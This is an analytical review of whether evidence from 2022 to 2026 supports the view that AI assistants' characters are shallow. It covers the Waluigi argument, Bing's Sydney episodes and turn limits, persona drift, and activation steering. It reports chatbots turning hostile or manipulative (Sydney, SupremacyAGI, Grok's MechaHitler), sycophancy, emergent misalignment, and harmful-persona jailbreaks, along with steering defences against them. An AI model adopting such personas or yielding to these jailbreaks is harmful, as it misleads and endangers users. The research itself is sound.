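Roger Dearnaley, a later supporter, restated the extension in general terms in 2026. For a base model, the probability of some behaviour *b* is P(*b* | corpus, context), where the corpus is the pre-training text. For an assistant, it becomes P(*b* | corpus, assistant training, context). Each item after the bar updates the probabilities, so assistant training changes the probabilities at the start of a conversation, and the conversation can change them again. Dearnaley cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can make any behaviour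 likely if the behaviour has a non-zero probability and is common enough in some recognisable part of the training text. The prompt may have to be long.

Dearnaley admits that reinforcement learning may not work like a Bayesian update, and adds a separate correction because RLHF and the usual ways of sampling text make rare behaviour even rarer. Dearnaley also says that the early account of simulators did not cover assistants, and calls the additions obvious in retrospect. The additions may well be natural in Worrall's sense, but Dearnaley wrote them down after the experiments they were meant to explain, so they cannot be evidence that anyone expected the results.

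### Superficial alignment

People easily confuse the shallow-character view with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (May 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment training teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 examples in the style of a helpful assistant to test this. If training on them had not produced a decent assistant, that would have been evidence against the hypothesis.

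The hypothesis concerns how little training a model needs to acquire a style, not how easily it loses one. A receptionist can learn in a minute to answer the phone with the company's name and still be doing it thirty years later. The hypothesis also does not cover values, unless one counts them as part of the format.

Later researchers found problems with the superficial alignment hypothesis even on its own terms. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies showed only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, and left open how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis's supporters had made seemingly unrelated claims. Some stressed that a model needs few examples, some that few of its parameters have to change,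 and others that a good prompt is enough. Critics, in turn, exploited the lack of precise definitions for terms such as "knowledge".

### The Waluigi argument

Nardo (2023) made the boldest early forecast about trained assistants in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, claiming that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The post appeared on 3 March 2023, a few weeks after Bing's outbursts, and is named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a Nintendo hero.

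1. A model's next word is a blend of what every character who fits the conversation might say. Each new line changes the weight of each character, roughly as Bayes' rule requires.
2. A description of a good character also fits a bad one who is pretending. Nardo's example is a script in which a chatbot called Bob declares that he hates croissants. Bob may be sincere, or he may be a secret croissant lover living under a breakfast tyranny.
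3. The text that models learn from makes the pretender a serious possibility. People tend to state rules where others break them, and a story with a hero usually has a villain with the opposite traits. The villain also takes little extra information to specify. Once a writer has listed the hero's traits, it is enough to reverse them.
4. Evidence can eliminate the sincere Bob but not the pretender. If Bob praises croissants, he was never sincere. If he condemns them, he may still be pretending.
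5. Every reply therefore carries some risk of a collapse into the pretender, and no reply can produce a collapse the other way. In a long enough conversation the pretender takes over and stays.

The last step implies that a user cannot easily talk a chatbot back into its good character. One of Nardo's two grounds for the conjecture was a set of published conversations in which Bing turned rude and never became polite again, so those conversations cannot also count as a successful prediction. But the conjecture also applied to later chatbots, and a chatbot that turned hostile and then became polite again in the same conversation would be evidence against it. Nardo did not expect RLHF to help, because a bad character that was good at pretending would give the raters what they wanted and survive the training.

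Readers replying to *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* soon found a mistake in the final step of its argument. Suppose the sincere character always answers A, the pretender answers A or B at random, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A then doubles the odds that the character is sincere. The chance of ever seeing a B is one half, the same as the initial chance of a pretender, and a longer conversation cannot raise it above that.

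Others defended Nardo by pointing out that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If it can process only the last ten replies, the odds in favour of sincerity cannot rise above 1,024 to 1. Each reply then has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, and sooner or later one will appear. Nardo agreed about the effect of limited memory but conceded that collapse isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word for ever.

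Under this defence, the forecast also depends on context length. For a model that sees the last hundred replies, the same calculation puts the chance of a B below one in 10³⁰. Models now take in far more text than they did in 2023, so by this reasoning spontaneous collapse should have become rarer.

Another reader disputed the claim about RLHF. Raters would also have approved of a character who behaves perfectly during training and later rants about toaster ovens, the reader argued, yet nobody worries about that character. Training favours one character over another only if the two behave differently during training, and Nardo had not shown how the pretender would gain on the sincere character. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (September 2023) added an exception for simple properties already present in the training text, arguing that training a model towards one of these should not make its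 opposite easier to bring out.

Nardo took a greater risk of being wrong about assistants than the other authors did. Only a much weaker version of the original claim survived the discussion, namely that a bad turn may be harder to reverse than a good one.

### Whose forecasts count

These writers drew very different conclusions from similar ideas. Hubinger and colleagues thought carefully conditioning predictive models was the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work out of them, though they listed ways it might be fatal. Nardo concluded that RLHF was "irreparably inadequate" and probably making catastrophe more likely.

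Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were among the more hopeful writers. Their essay *AI is easy to control* had appeared by 1 December 2023, when Byrnes (2023) replied to it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. According to Byrnes, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. They also dismissed the argument that jailbreaks show AI to be hard to control. Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, criticised that passage in a comment on Byrnes's post. But he agreed with them that developers have advantages in controlling a neural network that nobody has in controlling a person, such as access to its internals and better control over its training and rewards.

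Those advantages would exist whether or not a network can play many characters. They would look less impressive if developers with full access kept failing to correct a model, but a chatbot that changes character mid-conversation doesn't obviously conflict with them. Belrose and Pope's low estimate of the risk is therefore not a forecast that follows from the shallow-character view.

Marks and colleagues credit janus, Andreas, Hubinger and Shanahan, but not Nardo, with earlier versions of their model. A supporter who could claim any forecast from this loose tradition could claim success whether the assistant stayed steady, as Alexander predicted, or collapsed, as Nardo thought inevitable.

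It is fairer to credit the view with a forecast only if the forecast follows from what these writers agreed on, plus assumptions that would have seemed natural at the time. They agreed that a base model can produce many characters and that the context helps select among them. This implies that a conversation can move a simple chatbot from one character to another, but it doesn't imply that post-training only weakly fixes the assistant's character, or that villains are harder to dislodge than heroes.

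The same rule applies to failures, so Nardo's retreat is not a defeat for the shallow-character view. A forecast can still be evidence about the person who made it, like the coin predictions in Maher's example, but these texts contain too few forecasts to show that anyone had a reliable method.

### Steering, broad misalignment and resets

Early writers came closest to anticipating activation steering. Janus suggested in one sentence that people might control a model by conditioning on its internal variables as well as by prompting it. Andreas had done something very similar with the toy encyclopedia. Andreas also suggested that once researchers understood how models represent intentions, they might be able to make a model write with a given goal just by translating the goal into that representation. Hubinger and colleagues hoped for tools that could directly change a model's picture of the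 world, for instance to make it assume that no other AIs exist.

Only Andreas's account would have been seriously weakened if such interventions had failed, because its claim that representations shape the text depended on them. None of the three predicted that adding a vector to a trained assistant's activations would change its character. Researchers were in any case already running the first steering experiments in 2022.

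Nobody in these texts predicted emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Nardo came close with the idea that a villain is the hero with every trait reversed, which implies that bad traits should arrive together. But Nardo expected a line of dialogue to trigger the change in an assistant that had received ordinary, well-intentioned training. Dearnaley came closer to predicting emergent misalignment in a December 2023 passage on deceit.

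None of these writers presented the effect of a context reset as a prediction either, though it follows directly from what they wrote. If a conversation has overwritten the script that Shanahan and colleagues describe, deleting the conversation restores the original script. Janus mentioned in passing that GPT typically carries nothing over from one call to the next. The collapse that Nardo called permanent also ends when the transcript that caused it is deleted.

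## February 2023 onwards: why a new conversation restores the assistant

Nearly every account of how chatbots work, including the early ones about characters, implies that a hostile chatbot will behave normally again in a new conversation, so this reset is a poor test of the shallow-character view. The best-known case of such a reset is Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

### Sydney and the five-turn limit

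Microsoft opened a preview of the chatbot in early February 2023. Its developers had code-named the project Sydney, and the chatbot sometimes called itself that. Fortune (2023) reported that it insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told those who corrected it to change their attitude. During a two-hour conversation, it repeatedly told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and said his spouse did not.

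Microsoft had published an explanation the night before Roose's column appeared, as GeekWire noted. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Bing could become repetitive or lose its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company thought that very long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft was already considering a tool for starting from scratch. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that the length and range of their chat might have contributed, though he did not know why Bing had declared its love.

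On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to click a broom icon to start again. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explained that "context needs to be cleared so the model won't get confused." Users asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* announced new limits of six and 60. By June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

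These posts don't show how much the limits achieved, because they give no rates of bad behaviour before and after, and Microsoft was changing the model at the same time. A limit on conversation length also can't prevent a shift that takes one message. In February 2024, according to Understanding AI, users found a single prompt that made Microsoft's chatbot call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship. Microsoft's testers may also have had earlier warning than the company suggested. Scott said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had apparently become hostile months before, writing "You are alone and powerless" to a user in India.

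### Why every theory expects a reset to work

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document from that April, called the problem "conversational drift". It also listed what the model received at each turn: the user's message, the recent conversation, a standing set of instructions and some search results. Leaving the search results aside, the probability of a reply to a given message is

P(reply | *w*, *i*, *h*),

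where *w* stands for the model's weights, *i* for the standing instructions and *h* for the conversation so far. Only *h* changes as people chat. A reset empties it, so the probabilities return to exactly what they were before the conversation began. Individual replies may still differ, because the model chooses its words partly at random, but the old conversation can't affect them.

This argument doesn't depend on what the network does with its inputs. Someone who believed that Sydney was a single malevolent agent with no other characters would also have to expect it to return to its starting mood for the next user. Andréoletti, who attributes jailbreaks to a rule that fails on unfamiliar inputs, would also have to expect a reset to restore the original behavior, because it removes those inputs.

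Researchers who study drift have several explanations that don't require a cast of characters. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews three of them:

- As a conversation grows, the model pays less attention to the instructions at the start.
- The model lacks the control to hold on to an instruction while other material competes with it.
- Training on people's ratings has taught the model to give socially desirable replies, which may compound the problem.

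All three imply that an empty conversation restores the original behaviour.

The success of resets therefore fails the test of rival-relative novelty. It would fail even if janus had predicted it in 2022, because that prediction would have been about as safe as predicting that a calculator will show zero when someone presses "clear". The opposite result also would not have counted against the theory. If Sydney had stayed hostile in a new session, engineers would have looked for stored data they had forgotten to delete, and nobody would have needed to give up a belief about the model's character.

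Starting a new conversation can also fix problems unrelated to character. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to build up 60. A model received either the whole problem at once or one fact per turn from a simulated user. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score fell from about 90% to 65% when the facts arrived one at a time.

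On four of these tasks they also compared continuing a conversation with starting afresh:

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, then all repeated in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All in one message, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

In the second and third rows the model's last message contains the same facts, so the difference of 14 to 18 points comes from keeping the old conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models guess at an answer too early and then rely on the guess. They advise users to start again.

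Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, they replaced a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, and its next answer was often as good or better. In one case a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the model copied a setting from its previous code that did not belong in the new code. With the earlier reply removed, it wrote correct code. Deleting the entire history, however, made answers much worse, because many questions depend on what came before. *ERGO* (2025) describes a system that resets the conversation automatically when the model's predictions become unusually uncertain. The system combines the user's messages into one new prompt and drops the model's replies, which improved performance by 56.6% over standard methods.

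Understanding AI explains persona drift in much the same way, saying that a model continues in the style of its earlier replies. A model that miscounts snowballs and one that flatters a deluded user may both be building on their own mistakes, and explaining either case doesn't require assuming a second character.

### Which conversations cause drift

The fact that assistants drift is more informative than the fact that a new conversation restores them, since Alexander, for one, had expected a stable assistant. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that as an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might at first direct a suicidal user to a hotline and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The model's weights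 do not change during a chat, so the training remains in place but has less effect on the replies. OpenAI later reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

Lu and colleagues tested whether conversation length alone caused the drift. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another AI model playing the user, and tracked how far the models' activations moved from those of the default assistant. The models drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI but barely moved in those about code or writing, although the conversations with drift were no longer than the others.

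Models moved away from the assistant character when users disclosed distress, pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded descriptions of their experience or asked for writing in a particular voice. They stayed in character when asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice. The shallow-character view had not predicted this pattern. Understanding AI calls the reason unclear but reports one researcher's suggestion. Developers train some assistants to deny having preferences that they do seem to have, which makes the character hard to maintain on these subjects. This explanation may be right, but it was offered after the result was known.

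Lu and colleagues also found that a numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted where the model's next reply would fall, explaining between 53% and 77% of the variation in position. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that the position depends most strongly on the latest message, and less on where the model was before.

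So the latest message is the best predictor they report, but they did not test the earlier position alongside it. They also pooled all four domains, so a message may predict the position partly because it shows whether it comes from a coding session or a therapy session. Another of their experiments suggests that history matters too. They gave a model one of 275 roles, asked it a harmless question, then made a harmful request from a fixed set of 440. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The requests were the same each time, so the difference must have come from what preceded them. But the role was part of that, and it could have caused both the first position and the later harm. A cleaner test would assign no role and send identical messages after conversations that had drifted by different amounts.

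Results from much longer coding sessions complicate the finding that coding keeps a model in character. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied the context at various points and added an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that would normally disclaim preferences might answer "Python". On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless filler of the same length.

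The filler was equally long, so length cannot explain the gap. The shift was also present at the first checkpoint and did not grow, which does not fit gradual slippage. However, it was a change of manner, and a favourite programming language is little evidence of bad values. The average size of the shift also depended heavily on which AI model did the scoring. Newer models vary widely. In September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 barely moved.

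### Recovery without a reset

Theories that all predict a new conversation will restore the assistant can differ on what should restore it within the same conversation. If drift comes from the growing distance to the original instructions, it should get worse as the conversation gets longer, until someone repeats the instructions. If the context determines which character the model plays, a few typical assistant requests should help. If Nardo was right that the collapse is permanent, nothing said later in the conversation should bring the assistant back.

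The most direct evidence is one conversation in Lu and colleagues' study. A user told the model Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it complied with unethical requests. Its activations moved further from the assistant when the user asked about the broker's background and back towards it when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough requests for explanations, the activations returned to the assistant's normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials. This counts against permanent collapse, at least for a role that a user has assigned. Fading attention to the broker instruction could explain the eventual return but not the movement in both directions. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single conversation and Qwen did not refuse in the other half of the trials.

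Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's usual manner by inserting a short exchange, but the exchange included the statement "You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences". A model that then says it has no such preferences may be following an instruction. On other tests, which measured whether the model kept to a required format, a similar exchange that did not mention the assistant's identity worked equally well. They also studied compaction, a partial reset in which a coding tool replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. It restored almost nothing, with an average change of only 0.03 points across 169 events.

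*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an agent called Paul, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that one day began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had accidentally been sending the instructions describing Paul only when a session began, and not when it resumed. In a reconstruction with automated status checks, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong without the instructions, compared with none of 20 with them. Restoring the instructions mid-conversation brought Paul back in all five cases.

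Any theory on which models follow instructions would predict that the agent would stop being Paul once the instructions disappeared. It is more interesting that the agent reverted to Claude, its trained default, even though the transcript was full of examples of Paul. This suggests that post-training fixes a model's character more firmly than a prompt does. Conversation could still sustain Paul for a while, since the agent lost the persona in none of the 20 sessions where a rich exchange with a person came just before the instructions disappeared.

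In Fraile Navarro's results, contradicting the agent brought back normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. A normal-sounding reply is also weak evidence that the original character has returned. In a follow-up, 18 agents that seemed to have recovered were asked whom the user was talking to, and only one answered as Paul.

### Drift that returns through memory

Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, so a new conversation no longer always starts with an empty context. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a widely used template with an instruction to begin each session by reading a file about who the agent is and the agent's notes from the last two days. If the agent wrote those notes while out of character, reading them may lead it out of character again.

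Several studies show that stored text can carry bad behaviour across a reset. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models on the same queries with and without saved memories about the user. Without the memories, the models were much less sycophantic, meaning less prone to telling users what they want to hear, but they still failed about 30% of the time. A reset therefore restores a model's opening behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is good. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that existing memory systems do not reliably prevent sycophancy. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents without memory did nothing unsafe in one set of tests. In another set, an agent that accumulated experience behaved safely until a sudden collapse at round 60.

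Public posts can serve as memory too. In July 2025, the version of xAI's Grok that answers people on X began calling itself MechaHitler in one conversation after another. It could read a live feed of posts, including reactions to its own. The Grok on xAI's website, which may not have had that feed, did not change. Understanding AI considers it plausible that the feed carried the persona from one conversation to the next, but nobody has shown that it did.

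These results trace the behaviour to text the model reads, and every theory allows for that. The shallow-character view would gain more support if one trait recorded in the notes brought back a whole character, including traits not in the notes. No published study appears to have tested this.

Developers sometimes want information to carry over into a new conversation. If a person mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another, the assistant would otherwise have no record of it. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" in such cases, and the assistant can use them in later conversations for a limited time. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

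### When the change is in the weights

A new conversation should fail to restore the assistant if training has changed the model itself. Emergent misalignment is the clearest example, since the retrained models give alarming answers to ordinary questions without a hostile conversation first. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that modify themselves: training on their own output makes them refuse fewer unsafe requests, while accumulated experience can override their original constraints. Clearing the stored experience would fix only the second problem.

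If a new conversation does not restore the assistant, an engineer can infer that the fault lies outside the conversation, but cannot tell whether training changed a character, a habit or a rule. The result would support the shallow-character view only if the retrained model showed a recognizable set of traits that its training examples did not contain.

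## 2022 to January 2026: steering a model's character through its activations

Unlike a context reset or retraining, activation steering can change an assistant's manner without changing the model's input or weights. Steering also changes what a model talks about and which facts it states, and it worked early on in a network that had never processed text. The change in manner may therefore not be direct evidence that the assistant's character is shallow.

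### Adding a difference of averages

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. The vector from bard to assistant, or between any other two contrasting conditions, comes from the activations at one layer:

*v* = mean(*a*₁) − mean(*a*₂),

where *a*₁ stands for the activations under the first condition and *a*₂ for those under the second. Later, while the model is working on something else, a researcher replaces the activations *h* at that layer with

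*h* + *αv*

and lets the remaining layers finish as usual. The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way.

Real models have thousands of numbers per layer, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two of the assistant's replies give the activations (5, 4) and (3, 6), and two of the bard's give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so *v* = (3, 4). Now suppose the activations in a later conversation are (2, 1). Adding half of *v* gives (3.5, 3), which is much closer to the assistant's average. Adding ten times *v* gives (32, 41), which is far from anything the model produces by itself, and later layers may turn it into nonsense.

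The same vector can also be used to measure how far activations lie along the direction from bard to assistant. The vector has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results gives a score, called a projection. The bard's average scores 1.4 and the assistant's 6.4. The conversation scored 2 before steering and 4.5 after it.

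### Restaurant reviews, a mouse and a wedding

Subramani, Suresh and Peters steered a small base model in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (May 2022), four months before janus published *Simulators*. They hypothesized that a model already contains the information needed to write any given sentence. For each sentence, they searched for a vector that would make the model produce it, and they recovered the sentences almost perfectly. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews, did the same for 100 negative ones, and used the difference between the two averages to change the tone of other sentences. At a strength of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". At the same strength in the other direction, a sentence praising the taste of something became repetitive text about bitter taste.

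They had reason to expect some success, because other researchers had already controlled models by manipulating hidden layers. They did not mention characters in their argument.

The clearest forecasts come from an early 2023 project in which Alex Turner and a small team studied a network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations at every step, the mouse largely ignored the cheese.

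Turner conjectured that similar arithmetic could change a language model's tendencies, such as how nice it is, and initially gave this a 60% chance. Turner lowered the estimate to 35% on 4 March and raised it to 65% on 9 March, after more results and some reading of related work. Turner also gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work on at least seven of 14 other maze networks. It worked on 13, though one result was ambiguous, and the last network never took a detour to reach cheese. After the team had run preliminary tests on language models, but before publishing any results, Turner asked readers for forecasts, including whether vectors for love, truth-telling and speaking French would work.

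These forecasts had dates and numbers and could have turned out wrong, but they did not come from the shallow-character view. Turner was extrapolating from mazes and admitted to being "(theoretically) confused why any of this works". The team's background was in shard theory, which holds that a trained network has several goals and that its situation determines which are active. This resembles the idea that context selects a character, but in shard theory the goals come from the network's own training, not from the people in its training text.

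Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) published the full language-model results that August in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted a model's activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added the difference to the model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." When they added a wedding vector, the model used wedding-related words in over 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% normally.

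One of their reasons for hope does start from a model that imitates many writers. They imagined one trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Perhaps no prompt could get eloquent mathematics out of it, because nobody in its training text wrote any, but steering might activate the eloquence and the mathematics together. If they were right, steering can go beyond choosing among the writers in the training text and produce a new one.

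Other researchers soon used steering for more practical purposes. Turner and colleagues credit Kenneth Li's group with independently developing a similar method to make answers more truthful. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged each vector over hundreds of contrasting pairs to reduce noise, and applied the vectors to models trained with RLHF. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in a model's activations that influences whether it refuses a request.

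### Why steering works without characters

Adding numbers to roughly the right place in memory would make most programs crash or produce garbage. Turner and colleagues use the linear representation hypothesis to explain why language models are different. According to this hypothesis, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in its activations, and that direction stays about the same across many inputs. Adding the direction for weddings would then make the later layers compute as if the input had mentioned weddings.

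This explanation doesn't depend on characters, and it applies to much more than character. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) lists a loving tone, reciting a country's capital and telling the truth among the things researchers had steered. If a model also represents the assistant's manner as a direction, researchers can steer that too. The general success of steering therefore fails the test of rival-relative novelty. The mouse is the clearest example, because a vector changed what it appeared to want even though its network had learned no characters from books.

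Steering also doesn't show that whatever it changes is shallow. A surgeon can make a patient laugh by stimulating part of the brain, but this doesn't show that the patient's sense of humour is superficial. Likewise, a vector that changes a model's answers about capital cities doesn't show that its knowledge of geography is superficial. Steering experiments support the shallow-character view only if they reveal something specific to character that linear representation doesn't already imply.

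### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied steering to character traits. According to *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture by the post-training researcher Lambert, their method needs only a written description of the trait. Another model uses it to write pairs of prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The "persona vector" is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompts. An AI judge then scores from 0 to 100 how strongly replies show the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also measures what the model does, such as how many dollars it shares in a bargaining game.

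Chen's group extracted vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination, the tendency to make things up. According to Lu and colleagues, these vectors could also detect changes of character caused by further training. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) independently found support for the basic claim in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using the same extraction method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Before steering, the models' scores for sycophancy and hallucination ranged from 4% to 34%. Subtracting the vectors brought every score below 6%, and the replies stayed coherent in five of the six combinations of model and trait. In the sixth, hallucination in Llama, coherence fell to 40%.

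However, a sycophancy vector that changes only sycophancy doesn't show that a model has a set of characters, because the result fits equally well with a model that controls each trait separately. The shallow-character view implies that traits should change together in groups.

Tang and colleagues came close to testing this with a method called preventative steering, which Chen and Arditi had recommended. When developers must train a model on data that shows a bad trait, they add the trait's vector during the training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait, and remove it afterwards. Tang and colleagues trained models on data full of hallucinations, with and without the vector. They then measured how often attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded:

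| Model | Successful attacks, trained without the vector | Successful attacks, trained with the vector | Hallucination score, trained with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Training on made-up facts apparently also made the models less willing to refuse. The vector then restored much of the refusal but left most of the hallucination in place. A supporter of the view could explain the first result by saying that a generally careless character had taken over, but the second shows that the vector did not bring back the old assistant with all its traits. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vectors are partly entangled with refusal, which would explain the results without any characters. The sycophancy vectors had small effects on safety, and the direction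 of these effects differed across the three safety tests.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied whole characters, using 275 roles that ranged from editor to leviathan. They wrote five sets of instructions for each role and asked the model the same 240 questions under each set, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations separately for replies in which the model fully became the character and replies in which it played along but still called itself an AI. A role could therefore yield two vectors, and each of the three models had between 377 and 463 in total.

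They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. Between four and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the vectors, which is few for such varied roles. The roles fell in nearly the same order along the first direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Their order was less consistent along the second and third. The default assistant lay almost at one end of the first direction but far from the ends of the other leading directions.

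Later experiments used a simpler definition of the Assistant Axis, the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles the model fully played. It points in much the same direction as the first principal component.

Steering the models away from the assistant character made them more likely to fully adopt other roles. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. With some steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, a model playing a software debugger became a character called C-17 that prayed to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose when steered strongly. Qwen tended to invent human lives, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities.

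Lu and colleagues also tested steering in the opposite direction, towards the assistant, using 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Without steering, these succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, while the same kinds of question asked without a jailbreak got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Steering reduced the harm considerably, usually without causing a refusal. For example, when Llama was cast as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested vandalism before steering and boycotts after. The small share of refusals is evidence that the axis is not just the refusal direction, since steering along that direction should produce mostly refusals.

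Constant steering also affects replies that were fine already, so they devised a gentler method, activation capping. It replaces *h* with

*h* − *u* · min(⟨*h*, *u*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *u* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *u*⟩ is the projection and *τ* is a floor. If the projection is above the floor, nothing happens. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of the axis to reach it. In the two-number example, with a floor of 5, the activations (2, 1) score 2 and fall short by 3. Capping adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores exactly 5.

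Lu and colleagues set the floor near the assistant's typical score and applied it to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The researchers chose these settings after comparing many on the same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works. Even with a 60% reduction, more than a quarter of the jailbreaks would still have worked.

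Capping is good evidence that interventions that take little effort can move a model back towards its usual character, which is one part of the shallow-character view, but it doesn't show why they work.

### How surprising the axis was

Lu and colleagues say in their introduction that one might suspect that the assistant corresponds to a direction or region among the activations, and that they set out to investigate this. The hypothesis and the result appeared together in January 2026, so there is no earlier text to check. They also found more than they had hypothesized, namely that the assistant's direction was the leading one and that a base model had it too.

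They interpreted the first principal component after looking at which roles lay at each end, which is accommodation. But they then used that interpretation to predict that moving along the axis would change how readily a model gives up its identity. On Worrall's account, the success of this prediction supports the claim that the direction measures likeness to the assistant. It supports the shallow-character view only if that view implied such a direction and its rivals did not.

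Neither janus nor Andreas, writing earlier, implied which difference between characters would be the largest. A first direction that separated heroes from villains, with the assistant somewhere in the middle, would also have been consistent with what they wrote.

A rival view could have predicted at least part of the result. If post-training only drills a model in one way of answering, with no character behind it, the model's activations would still differ greatly between that way of answering and others, and the default would lie at one extreme. The study's design may also have contributed to the result, because many roles supplied one vector from replies that kept the AI identity and another from replies that dropped it. Likeness to the assistant was therefore among the differences that the analysis had to find. However, Lu and colleagues found a similar leading direction across 240 traits,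 running from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter, which makes it less likely that their choice of roles explains everything.

The evidence that the axis existed before post-training would be harder for such a rival to absorb, but it is thinner than short accounts suggest. It comes from two experiments:

- To get the nearly identical dimensions in Gemma's base version, the researchers gave it the replies that the finished Gemma had written in its various roles. The match shows that a base model registers the differences between those texts. It doesn't show that the base model would organise characters in the same way when writing for itself.
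- They took the axis from finished versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the base versions, which had to complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

The second experiment is the better one. It suggests that a direction which represents "assistant" after post-training already represented something like "helpful professional" before it. In its summary, Anthropic goes further and says that the researchers also extracted the axis from the base models and found it very similar, whereas in the paper they describe extracting it from the finished versions. Lu and colleagues mention neither the leading component nor base models in the abstract of the later conference version. The findings about these are the two that someone with a rival view would have had least reason to expect,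 though leaving them out of the abstract doesn't retract them.

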